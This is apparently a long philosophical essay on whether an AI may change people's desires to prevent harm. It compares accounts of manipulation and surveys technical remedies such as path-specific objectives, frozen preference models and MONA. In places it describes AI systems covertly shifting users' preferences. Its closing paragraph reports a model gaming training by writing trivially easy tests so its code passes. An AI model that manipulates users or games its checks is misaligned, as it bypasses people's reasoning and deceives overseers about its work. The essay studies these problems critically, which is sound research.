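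Frankfurt's argument stops working once the God Machine intervenes. The argument depends on Black doing nothing, so that Jones's own reasons explain his decision. If Jones had been about to refuse and Black had changed his mind, Black's intervention would explain the decision, and Jones would deserve no credit. This follows even on theories consistent with Frankfurt's view. Pugh describes one, from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which a person can be responsible without having alternatives as long as the action comes from his own ability to respond to reasons. When the God Machine changes the would-be murderer's mind, his decision to spare his brother does not come from that ability. He may approve of the decision afterwards, but the machine could have produced that approval too.

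The idle-mechanism defence therefore covers only people who were no danger to anyone. When the machine prevents a murder, it has acted, so Persson and Savulescu must instead argue that the victim's life matters more than the would-be killer's freedom to take it. They may well be right, but Frankfurt's example does not support this argument.

The machine's secrecy would also cause trouble for innocent people. The paper *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* argues that people could not give themselves or others deserved praise for refraining from a grave wrong. A man who remembers being furious with his brother and then calming down would not know whether he had calmed himself or the machine had calmed him.

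### Motives that a person already disowns

A more modest case for changing desires involves a person who asks for the change. In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) imagines that Smith can take a pill that weakens certain emotions and can reasonably expect it to improve his motives. The pill has no side effects, and Smith chooses freely and for the best possible reasons. Douglas focuses on emotions such as racial aversion and violent impulses because they can interfere with both sympathy and clear reasoning. People who disagree about what makes a motive good could therefore agree that Smith would sometimes be better off without these emotions.

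In his later paper, Douglas gives the example of James, a district judge with a racist upbringing. James knows that feelings from his childhood still incline him to recommend harsher sentences for African-American defendants, and a drug could reduce this bias. Douglas argues that weakening an emotion that distorts someone's reasoning can make him freer, because it removes an obstacle between him and what he sincerely judges to be right. He is more cautious about adding desires, because a treatment that gave someone a powerful new urge to donate to charity might take away some of his freedom to be immoral.

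This reasoning supports treating the drinker who wants to be rid of her craving, or a violent man who is ashamed of his temper. It doesn't support treating the man who hates his brother and thinks his brother deserves to die, because treatment would remove a desire he endorses. The people who most endorse their wish to do harm may also be among the most dangerous.

Persson and Savulescu go further than Douglas. They say that using hormones to reduce the sex drive of men who are sexually attracted to children takes away no freedom, because the law already forbids these men to act on the desire. They would also like researchers to find a treatment that redirects the desire towards adults. Only trials can establish how much harm such treatments prevent. The argument about freedom is insufficient, though, because a law against an act gives the state no authority over the desire to commit it.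 The same reasoning would let a government that banned a religion treat people for wanting to pray.

Changing desires could also remove good motives along with bad ones, which Harris calls a "baby and bathwater" problem. Anger at someone who has tortured a friend is part of caring about the friend. Douglas agrees that the same emotion can help or hinder morality in different circumstances, and he takes seriously the record of people who meant to improve others and did the opposite. In 1969 the Yale physiologist José Delgado published a book about controlling behaviour by stimulating the brain, in the hope of creating happier, less cruel people. Within months other scientists were defending brain stimulation as a way to quell civil rights riots, and doctors later used the techniques to try to "cure" homosexuality. Douglas concludes that changing emotions directly is sometimes wrong, but that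 critics have yet to show that it usually is. That is reasonable for a judge who takes a pill, but an AI that treated a whole population would repeat any mistake about which desires are harmful in everyone it treated.

### Who would hold the power

Harris doubts that a machine clever enough for this work would keep to the purposes its makers gave it. He imagines it concluding that the pleasures of sight and sex lead people into temptation, and engineering all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. This outlandish example follows the same logic as removing desire in the alcohol city.

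In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow objects even to a God Machine that never makes a mistake. He argues from the republican idea of freedom that a citizen whom the machine leaves alone is still like a kind master's slave, because the techniques that stop a murderer could control any other motive. Persson and Savulescu compare the machine to the law, which restricts people without enslaving them, but they admit that people can break laws and could not disobey the machine. They think the horror of the acts it prevents justifies this. However, horror at murder does not protect people from whoever might later extend the list of acts the machine prevents.

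Sparrow also denies that altering someone's brain is equivalent to educating them, even if both have the same effect on the brain. A teacher owes the pupil reasons, and the pupil may answer with better ones and change the teacher's mind. Someone who alters the pupil's brain treats her as an object to adjust. Sparrow accepts that people may use drugs to change their own motives, but he objects to doing this to others.

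Sparrow's practical objection concerns who would run the programme. If human beings are too wicked to handle powerful technology, it is odd to trust them with one that controls motives. A government could use it to make citizens docile, which is probably easier than making them good. A country would need strong democratic institutions and educated citizens who respect one another's rights before it would be wise to let its government have this power. Sparrow suspects that such a country could deal with war and terrorism without the technology.

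Persson and Savulescu doubt that anyone will ever build the God Machine, but use it to test whether people have good reasons for recoiling from it. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, reviewed 85 articles on improving morality by biomedical means and judged the debate too speculative, with very little attention to safety and side effects. They wanted ethicists to discuss realistic treatments for particular disorders instead. An AI that can hold a conversation could try to change a standing desire without drugs or modified neurons. It could spend every evening for a year talking to the man who hates his brother. Whether that resembled the work of Sparrow's teacher or Sparrow's brain-alterer would depend on how the AI talked to him.

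## The view that AI may persuade but not manipulate

Sparrow's teacher changes a pupil's mind by giving her reasons, and some people would let an AI change anyone's desires in the same way. On this view, the AI may talk a man out of hating his brother, or a woman out of wanting a nightly bottle of wine, as long as it gives them reasons they can examine and reject. It may not bypass their reasoning, even to save lives.

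*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), describes rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Such persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. The study defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The distinction is appealing because someone persuaded by good reasons has changed her own mind.

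An AI that keeps to reasons may prevent fewer deaths than one that manipulates, because reasons work best on desires that rest on a mistake. Suppose a quarter of the 50,000 people in the imaginary city who want to drink heavily have that desire because they are wrong about alcohol, and honest facts change only their minds. Deaths then fall from 400 a year to 300 (1,000,000 × 3.75% × 80% × 1%), whereas a secret craving suppressant that halved the number of people with the desire would cut deaths to 200. But reasons can also change desires that don't rest on a mistake. A man who loves whisky may want less of it once someone gets him to think about what his drinking does to his daughter.

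### Five ways to reduce heavy drinking

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, so they also disagree about what this view would forbid. Suppose the AI could use any of five measures:

- Risk figures: it tells heavy drinkers, accurately, that one in a hundred of them dies each year, and how far the risk falls if they cut down.
- A true story: it shows them a film about a real man who died of liver failure at 41, in which his daughter describes his last week.
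- Selective facts: it tells them that heavy drinking raises the risk of a certain rare cancer by half, but not that this means three cases in 100,000 people instead of two.
- A reordered feed: for six months, without telling them, it moves posts about hangovers up their social media feeds and posts about parties down.
- A companion chatbot: a chatbot that a lonely woman talks to every night turns cold whenever she has been drinking, and tells her why.

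### Coercion, deception and nudging

The philosopher Allen Wood defines coercion as leaving someone with only one acceptable choice. Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger cite this definition in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and point out that coercion depends on the victim's reasoning and leaves it intact. An AI that threatened to tell a man's employer about his drinking would coerce him without confusing him.

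Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, because people can also manipulate others without causing false beliefs. Deception does not require a lie. For example, someone who wants a friend to miss a flight can tell him about several real, recent plane crashes. Selective facts about cancer work in much the same way.

A nudge, a term from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, steers people by the way it presents a choice, without removing any option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level. Defenders of nudges say that some food has to be at eye level anyway. The entry replies that passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who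 deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, a feed must have some order, but this does not entitle an AI to pick the order that most changes what the user wants.

Some influences are neither persuasion nor manipulation. A man who wears a good suit to an interview gives the employer little reason to hire him, but few people would call the suit manipulative. The view therefore has a strict version, which allows the AI to influence people only by giving reasons, and a looser one, which allows anything short of manipulation. The looser version depends heavily on how its supporters define manipulation.

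### Getting round a person's reasoning

One common definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without their noticing the message. Such advertising probably doesn't work the way people imagine, but if it did, almost everyone would call it manipulation.

Few real tactics shut out reasoning completely. If manipulation must do so, nagging and guilt trips don't count, and perhaps none of the five measures does. If any non-rational influence counts, the definition covers far too much, including graphic warnings about texting while driving. The philosopher Michael Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people often believe a credible source without consciously thinking it over, and this is not usually manipulation either. The broader definition would also make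 the film about the dying man manipulative, although a heavy drinker has good reason to feel something when he watches it. Treating emotions as part of reason would avoid this result but leave open the original question of which emotional appeals are fair.

In a 2025 account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo drops the idea of bypassing. He thinks manipulators exploit a person's reasoning by intentionally interfering with her efforts to respond to her reasons. This fits the selective facts well, because the drinker reasons sensibly from the misleading information the AI gives her. The encyclopedia's objection is that reasons can be of several kinds, such as moral or prudential, and the account is hard to judge until its supporters say which they mean. The man who loves whisky may have a prudential reason to stop, but he may sincerely prefer a shorter life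 with whisky in it.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The reordered feed is the example that best supports their account. A user who loses interest in parties over six months will think her tastes changed on their own, so she can't object to the influence or allow for it. The definition also separates manipulation neatly from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open.

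However, some manipulation is open too. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, uses an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding his purpose. After a stressful event she relapses, her work suffers, and he gets the promotion.

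Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that this is not manipulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they do not. Neither label fits Gorin's example. The colleague left her free to refuse every glass, so he did not coerce her in Wood's sense, and he gave her no good reason to drink.

Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on the victim. If a car buyer notices that a salesman is playing on his pride, the account implies that he wasn't manipulated, even though the salesman behaved exactly as he would have with a less alert customer. Klenk fears that governments would then teach the public to spot tricks instead of stopping the people who use them. On the same account, a notice that the feed aims to reduce drinking would end the manipulation, even if the feed kept changing desires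 just as effectively. The notice would still be worth having, since users could switch the feed off. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) reaches the sensible compromise that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but fails for cases such as guilt trips.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. The classic example is Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs and makes him jealous without cause.

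This account deals with the film better than the idea of bypassing reason does. A man with a one in a hundred chance of dying each year should probably be frightened, so frightening him with the film does not wrong him. If the AI shows it to a woman who drinks two glasses of wine a week, she may become far more frightened than her risk justifies. The same film could therefore be manipulative for one viewer and not for another. In Noggle's original version, it would also matter whether the AI regarded her fear as excessive.

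Pressure is harder for Noggle's account to explain. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a terrible cook who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. Her alarm is appropriate and she may have no false beliefs, but he is plainly manipulating her. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to cover such cases, arguing that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, and that doing so is also a mistake.

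The companion chatbot is a problem for this extension. If the woman already thinks she should stop drinking, the chatbot's coldness pushes her towards her better judgement, but it still pressures her. She may be making a different mistake, for instance if she feels guilty about hurting a chatbot that has no feelings. But if she knows it has none and just misses its warmth, it is hard to find any mistake.

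### Indifference to reasons

Noggle's original account also requires an intention to lead someone astray, and it is unclear whether an algorithm that orders a feed intends anything. Klenk's own account does not require that intention. He holds that someone manipulates another person if he tries to get her to do, think or feel something and disregards whether his method reveals her reasons for it. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness but now calls it indifference. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that "carelessness" suggested laziness, although many manipulators plan with great care.

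An optimiser that has only the alcohol formula is almost a perfect example of indifference to reasons. It would send accurate figures to one drinker and disgusting pictures to another, depending on what reduced their drinking most. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk proposes testing whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if the one used had not revealed reasons. Researchers could try this on an AI by letting it send drinkers either the risk figures or a disgusting clip that contains no information. If the AI always sends whichever works better, it is indifferent to reasons even when it sends the figures.

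Klenk's account has the awkward consequence that even accurate risk figures can be manipulative. He accepts a similar verdict about a politician who cares nothing for the environment but wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting it. Those voters don't seem to have lost anything, and a drinker who learns her true risk from an indifferent optimiser is no worse off. Klenk doesn't claim that all manipulation is wrong, and he thinks parents often manipulate young children permissibly. His account is most useful as a warning about what the system might send next.

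### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies each account to the five measures. For bypassing reason, it uses the loose reading, on which any non-rational influence counts.

| Measure | Bypasses reason | Hidden | Causes a faulty mental state | Indifferent to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk figures | No | No | No | Only if the AI chose them just because they work |
| True story | Yes | No | Only if the fear is excessive | Only if the AI chose it just because it works |
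| Selective facts | No | The omission is | Yes | Yes |
| Reordered feed | Yes | Yes | Yes, if users come to think that few people enjoy parties | Yes |
| Companion chatbot | No | No | Only if the woman is wrong about its feelings | Yes |

The feed is the only measure that comes close to counting as manipulation on all four accounts. The disagreement about the chatbot is the most troubling, because the chatbot might not count as manipulation on three of them. The encyclopedia lists threatening to withdraw friendship, which it calls emotional blackmail, among ordinary manipulative tactics, and some philosophers define at least some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion.

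A tax on whisky also puts pressure on people, and few people call it manipulative, but everyone pays the same tax and voters can repeal it. The chatbot puts emotional pressure on one lonely person, and it can do so only because she has come to depend on it. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that emotional dependence on chatbots makes people easier to manipulate, and that telling them they are talking to an AI does not stop them forming close attachments. The chatbot's honesty about its coldness would therefore give her little protection.

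Some researchers combine these accounts. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adopts a broad definition that covers bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states and pressure, and concedes that it may be too broad. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that no strict definition is possible. He thinks people recognise manipulation by how much it resembles operating someone like a machine, which is a matter of degree. A broad definition seems reasonable as a list of methods that an AI talking to millions of people should have to justify. But forbidding all of those methods might rule out the film, which could save lives by making heavy drinkers as frightened as they ought to be.

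### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes on which an AI system's influence can vary. They find problems with using any of them to define manipulation, and they do not offer a single definition.

The first axis is whether the system has an incentive to influence people. Researchers can look for one by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows lead from the system's choices to their effects and on to its reward. If a path leads from the posts in a feed, through the user's desires, to the reward, the system has an incentive to change those desires. Manipulation does not require an incentive, however, since an untrained system making random choices has a very small chance of manipulating someone.

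Intent separates such accidents from systematic behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if it makes sense to see it as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective. They do not claim that it has a humanlike mind. One possible test is to change how people respond and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. If users began to ignore posts about hangovers and the feed switched to posts about weight gain, that would be evidence of intent. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

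Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware is unreliable, because they may be mistaken about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear what they need to know to count as aware. A user might know that an algorithm orders her feed but not how engineers trained it or what its objective is.

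Judging whether a system has caused harm requires a comparison with what would have happened if it had not acted. People's preferences change even without the system, so researchers can't treat every change as damage, and they will disagree politically about which changes are bad. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid that disagreement, but it would also make a program manipulative for choosing maths exercises to change what students believe about maths.

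The harm axis is particularly difficult to apply to harm-prevention objectives. The reordered feed is covert, and its designers gave it an incentive to change desires, but many of its users will live longer because of it. If manipulation has to leave people worse off, an AI that successfully prevents harm will hardly ever count as manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues avoid this result by distinguishing process harm from outcome harm. On their account, manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect a person's deliberation, so the feed would do process harm even to a user whose life it saved. Manipulation does outcome harm only if it also leads the person to believe or do something against her interests.

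### Whether a good end excuses manipulation

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. The encyclopedia's example is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and an interrogator who could manipulate her into revealing where it is. Most people would want him to do it. A common position is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but something else can outweigh it. In Marcia Baron's version, some manipulation, such as a feint in sport, isn't wrong at all. On the *pro tanto* view, the interrogator should still use an honest method if one would work.

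The city's drinkers are not much like the terrorist. She is about to kill other people, and there may be no time to reason with her. The drinkers mainly endanger themselves, and the AI has months to talk to each of them. To prevent 200 deaths in a year by halving the desire to drink, it would have to change what 25,000 people want, or 125 people for each death prevented. Over 20 years, that would fall to about six people per death if the change lasted and the population stayed the same.

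A closer comparison is the encyclopedia's example of a friend who manipulates a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. He supports a choice she made for herself, though helping her honestly would probably still have been better. The case for the chatbot would be stronger if the woman who talks to it had resolved to stop drinking and asked it to be cold with her when she lapsed, because she would have chosen the pressure. Her neighbour who loves whisky has made no such choice. Renzo argues that manipulating people for their own good still imposes an end on them, because it does not leave them free to decide whether to pursue it.

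Others doubt that manipulation needs much justification. Cohen argues that it is not typically bad, since people use it all the time to put nervous guests at ease and smooth over awkward moments. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. On Gibert's view, opponents of the feed would have to say which right it violates, and an obvious candidate is the right to mental integrity that Mendlow defends.

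An exception for good ends would be particularly risky in an AI with a harm-prevention objective, because everything it did would serve a good end. If its designers added a penalty that treated manipulating 1,000 people as equivalent to one death, the AI would still change the desires of 25,000 people if it estimated that doing so would prevent 200 deaths, because the penalty would equal only 25. A human interrogator rarely makes such a decision and may have to defend it in court. For an AI that would face this choice thousands of times a day, a nearly absolute ban seems safer, with exceptions that only people outside the system can approve.

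### Honest argument from a far more capable system

An AI that never manipulated anyone might still be extremely hard to resist. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments in which AI was persuasive mainly because of how much factual information its messages contained, not because of personal tailoring or the size of the model. They also report findings that AI models can be more persuasive than people who had an incentive to succeed. An AI might therefore halve the desire to drink heavily just by talking to people, though these experiments do not show that it could change a desire as persistent as a craving.

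Rational persuasion is supposed to respect autonomy because the person can scrutinise the evidence. A woman can think over three arguments from her doctor. If an AI gives her 200 true and relevant facts in one evening and answers every objection, she may agree only because she has run out of replies. That need not mean she has lost her autonomy, since someone who follows a good mathematical proof also runs out of replies and is right to accept the conclusion. But it matters whether she would have noticed if the argument had been bad.

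One way to find out would be to have the AI argue the opposite case to similar people, again using only true facts. If it persuaded them just as easily to keep drinking heavily, the woman's agreement probably depended more on which conclusion the AI argued for than on the strength of the reasons. If it failed, that would be some evidence that the reasons had persuaded her.

Honest argument can also go too far without becoming manipulation. The encyclopedia describes someone who keeps giving rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made it clear that she doesn't want to hear them. A rule against manipulation would allow an AI to do this every night, so people also need a way to make it stop.

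Sparrow's pupil could change her teacher's mind, but a man cannot change the mind of an AI that will keep trying to reduce his drinking whatever he tells it. To treat him as the teacher treats the pupil, the AI would have to present the best case for drinking as well as the case against, give him time to consult someone else, and accept that he might reasonably decide to keep drinking. Each of these precautions would leave some people still wanting to drink heavily, so an AI that scores higher whenever someone loses that desire has an incentive to skip them.

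## The view that AI should have nothing to gain from changing desires

An AI that gained nothing when a drinker lost her desire to drink would have no reason to skip those precautions. Some AI researchers want to build such systems. They look for the way a change in desire raises the AI's score and exclude that effect from the calculation. They leave open which desires are good and which methods count as manipulation.

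Giving the AI nothing to gain from changing desires would suit the city in the alcohol example, where residents will probably never agree on how much people ought to want to drink. Without that agreement, nobody can write a reward for the right amount of desire, but engineers may still be able to stop rewarding the AI for changing it.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Engineers can look for the route in a causal influence diagram, as they could for the reordered feed. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, require that its arrows never form a loop. The alcohol formula gives these paths:

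- decision → access to alcohol → deaths → score
- decision → desire to drink heavily → deaths → score
- decision → death rate among heavy drinkers → deaths → score

The AI can have an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a directed path from the AI's decision to its score. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Her decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so she has an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects the results, but she has no incentive to control it because her decision doesn't affect who falls ill.

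An AI that has something to gain from changing desires has what is formally called an instrumental control incentive. An AI has this incentive over X if the expected score of its best plan would change if X alone turned out as it would have under a different decision d. In symbols, E[U with X as under decision d] ≠ E[U], where U is the score. Suppose the AI's best plan is a campaign that halves desire. If desire alone stayed where it would have been without the campaign, 400 people would die instead of 200, so the AI has an incentive to control desire.

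Everitt and colleagues proved that the path test misses no incentives, because none can exist without a path, whatever the numbers are. A path means that some set of numbers would produce an incentive, but the diagram doesn't show whether the real numbers do, or how strong the incentive is. Someone also has to choose the nodes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* warns that it is hard to separate a person's preferences cleanly from their beliefs, which is a problem in the city.

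### Scoring actions as if desires followed a baseline

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned the diagram into a way of training an AI. A path-specific objective scores an action only by its effects along chosen paths in the diagram. They designed it for parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action, which they call delicate state. A reward may be hard to write because there is no accepted ranking of better and worse, as with political views, or because the law forbids trying to influence it, as with a share price. The desire to drink also seems delicate.

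The method needs a baseline, which is what would have happened to desires if the AI had done nothing or followed a default policy. Engineers then score each action in a simulation, where access and medical care respond to the action but desires do not:

Score of an action = expected reward if the AI takes the action and desires follow the baseline

The AI can't move the baseline, so it can't raise its score by changing desires. Its actions still affect what people in the real city want. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* calls this hiding an incentive, because the AI plans with a model of cause and effect that its designers deliberately made wrong.

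Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest several baselines. They consider it most principled to simulate how desires would develop under a default policy that people trust, such as the city's existing licensing rules. If nobody can simulate that, engineers can use a rule of thumb about how desires usually change, or fix desires at their present level. Fixing them is easy but can mislead. Suppose heavy drinking is going out of fashion anyway, and the share of adults who want it is about to fall from 5% to 3%. Halving access would then prevent 120 deaths a year. An AI that assumed the share would stay at 5% would expect halving access to prevent 200, and would restrict people more than the facts justified.

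The baseline also has to cover the whole future the AI plans for. Suppose engineers fixed the baseline level of desire at 5% for this year and measured it again next January. A campaign against the desire this year would lower next January's baseline, so an AI that planned over both years would gain from running it.

Experiments alone can't provide the scores when effects unfold over more than one step. To score a ban, engineers need to know how many people would die if the bars closed but desires developed as if they had stayed open, and no real city can meet both conditions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore rely on simulation or on further assumptions about causes, and an error in either will carry over into the score.

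### Ice cream and a blocked path

In their simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point because the ice cream has melted by then. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and trying to pass earns nothing. The agent can also push the person into a river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the short way.

An ordinary agent earns 10 points by barging and then taking the short way. If its designers had thought to deduct 11 points for barging, that plan would earn 10 − 11 = −1, and the agent would take the long way. The penalty works because everyone can see what has gone wrong and quantify it. People may be unable to do either when an AI changes desires.

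A path-specific objective gets the same result without the penalty. It treats the person's position as delicate and fixes it at "on the path". When the agent considers barging, it calculates the score as if the person were still standing there, so barging and then taking the short way scores 0. The agent takes the long way, which scores 1.

If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent accepts the new position and takes the short way for 10 points. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt count this flexibility as an advantage, since a rule against ever using the short way would waste the opportunity. The flexibility is also slightly disturbing, because an agent with this objective would gain nothing from the change in position that a rescue brings about, though the example includes no option to rescue the person.

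### The alcohol city with desire held at 5%

In the city, the AI's score would use the same formula as before, but with the share of adults who want to drink heavily fixed at 5%. A ban that halves access still cuts deaths from 400 to 200, so the AI gets credit for saving 200 people. A campaign that halves desire also saves 200 people, but the score still uses 1,000,000 × 5% × 80% × 1% = 400 deaths, so the AI gets no credit.

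| Measure | Real deaths per year | Deaths in the AI's score | Lives credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Access halved | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Desire halved | 200 | 400 | 0 |
| Both halved | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Honest facts change a quarter of drinkers' minds | 300 | 400 | 0 |
| Voluntary treatment cures 5,000 drinkers | 360 | 400 | 0 |

If the campaign costs anything, the AI will not run it. If it is free, the AI has no preference either way.

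The method gives defenders of act restriction a way to make the distinction they need between a law's purpose and its side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) links incentives of this kind to intention, since an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if that outcome helps it achieve its goal. An AI with this score might still change desires, but it would not do so in order to save lives.

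### Treatment and honest advice also earn nothing

The last row of the table shows the main drawback of this view. Suppose 5,000 drinkers ask for a drug that suppresses their cravings, it works for all of them, and forty fewer people die each year. The AI gets no credit for this, because the drug works by changing desire. If the AI had to fund the clinic from its own budget, it would earn more credit by closing the clinic and spending the money on licence inspectors.

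*Constructive Alignment* concedes that a no-intervention baseline helps limit manipulation but is insufficient where people's existing preferences already reflect harms such as addiction or violence. In those cases, it says, protecting people's agency may require intervention. It also allows other baselines, such as comparing an AI tutor's influence with a human tutor's. The city could likewise use as its baseline the desires people would have if good doctors treated everyone who asked. That would make the forecast of deaths more realistic, but the AI would still gain nothing by treating anyone, because its treatment wouldn't change the baseline.

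The city could instead reward the AI for each treatment request it meets. The AI's decisions could then affect its score by changing the number of requests, so it would gain by making people feel they need a cure. It would probably be safer for doctors to run the clinic on a budget the AI cannot influence.

The same problem affects honest advice. The woman who drinks wine for her heart stops wanting it when she learns the truth, but the AI earns no credit for telling her under a score that holds desire fixed. Engineers could count changes in desire that come through beliefs and exclude only those that come about by other means. The AI would then gain by correcting her mistake, but it would also gain by spreading the rumour about methanol. *Constructive Alignment* has a separate constraint that could prevent this, under which the system must not be expected to increase the factual errors that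 shape people's preferences. With that constraint added, the proposal comes close to the rule that AI may persuade but not manipulate, and it requires somebody to judge what is true.

### Frozen models of what people want

An older method in the same family is to train a model of people's preferences, freeze it, and score the AI by the model's predictions. Everitt and colleagues proposed this for a recommender that is rewarded for clicks. Its designers would instead reward it for the clicks the frozen model predicts. The recommender would then gain nothing by making users angrier or more predictable, because the model would still predict what they would have clicked before they changed.

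The method works only if the model describes people as they were before the recommender influenced them. Someone who has read nine angry posts may click on a tenth that she would otherwise have ignored, and a model trained on her clicks would include the effect of the first nine. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later showed that a frozen preference model is a path-specific objective with a fixed baseline.

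People keep changing after a model is frozen. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied this with equations and simulations of users who each have a personal AI assistant. At every step, the assistant moves its model of the user partway towards the user's current values, while the user's values drift towards the assistant's model. They found that an assistant that sticks strongly to its stored model can hold users back from adapting to a changing society, an effect known as preference lock-in. Users may not notice, because in the simulation they trust an assistant that agrees with them even when both are out of date.

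Updating the model more often reduces the delay. If a person's values change steadily and the assistant closes a tenth of the gap each month, its model ends up about ten months behind her. But each update also lets the assistant gain from changing her desires, because the new desires will enter the model that scores it. Tomašev and colleagues favour more adaptive assistants, which seems right for ordinary changes of taste. In the alcohol city, though, engineers froze the model to remove this incentive, and an adaptive model would restore it.

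### Penalties and limits on how far desires move

Engineers can also keep an objective that the AI could advance by changing desires, but penalise it for doing so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with simulated users. They listed a few preference changes they considered safe and penalised the recommender for moving users away from them, rather than trying to define bad changes. Their reference points included the user's initial preferences and how preferences would develop if a recommender picked items at random, which they used as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

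In practice, they estimated how much the recommended items would have appealed to the user at each reference point, and added these estimates to the usual engagement score. The table gives the results for recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement.

| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to users as they became | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Appeal to users as they were at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
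| Appeal to users after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary recommender pushed users towards one narrow set of preferences, and what it showed them at the end would not have appealed to them at the start. The higher total with the penalty is expected, since Carroll and colleagues trained the recommender to maximise it. It is more useful to know that the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. They also trained a recommender on a learned model of the users, without access to the true rules of the simulation, and the total still rose from 3.36 to 15.52. But they designed the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from shifting preferences, and real users may not behave that way.

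Penalties differ from path-specific objectives in two ways that matter for the city. First, the AI will accept a penalty whenever enough lives are at stake, just as it would accept a penalty for manipulation. Second, a penalty can give the AI a reason to stop people from changing. If it loses points whenever someone moves away from her initial preferences, it can avoid that loss by talking a drinker out of her own decision to quit. A path-specific objective gives the AI no reason to interfere with her decision. Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system that actively keeps preferences static.

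Carroll and colleagues would penalize the AI for shifting people's preferences, whereas *Constructive Alignment* would limit how far it may shift them. It caps both the distance the AI may move a person's preferences from the baseline at any step and the sum of these distances over time. Suppose the city let the AI reduce the share of adults who want to drink heavily by half a percentage point, from 5% to 4.5%. The AI would have a strong reason to use the whole allowance, because doing so would save 40 lives a year. It could also use the allowance by eliminating the desire in 5,000 people and leaving everyone else alone, so the limit would have to apply to each person separately. The proposal doesn't specify how to measure the distance or how large the caps should be.

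### Short planning horizons

A campaign to change people's desires takes months to yield a reward, so an AI that optimizes only for its next reward has less reason to run one. Carroll and colleagues found that short-sighted recommenders still pushed simulated users in the same direction as far-sighted ones, though less strongly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* has since proved that no choice of horizon solves the problem in every case.

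A short-sighted AI would also be poor at anything that needs planning. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address this by having an overseer look ahead for the AI. The AI optimises only the reward for its next step, but that reward includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the outcome. Using the same path test as before, they proved that the AI then has no incentive to control any later state or reward.

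Researchers tested the MONA training method on language models and in a toy grid. In one test, a model first wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that almost any code would pass, while MONA did not. When the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes, planned cheating could return.

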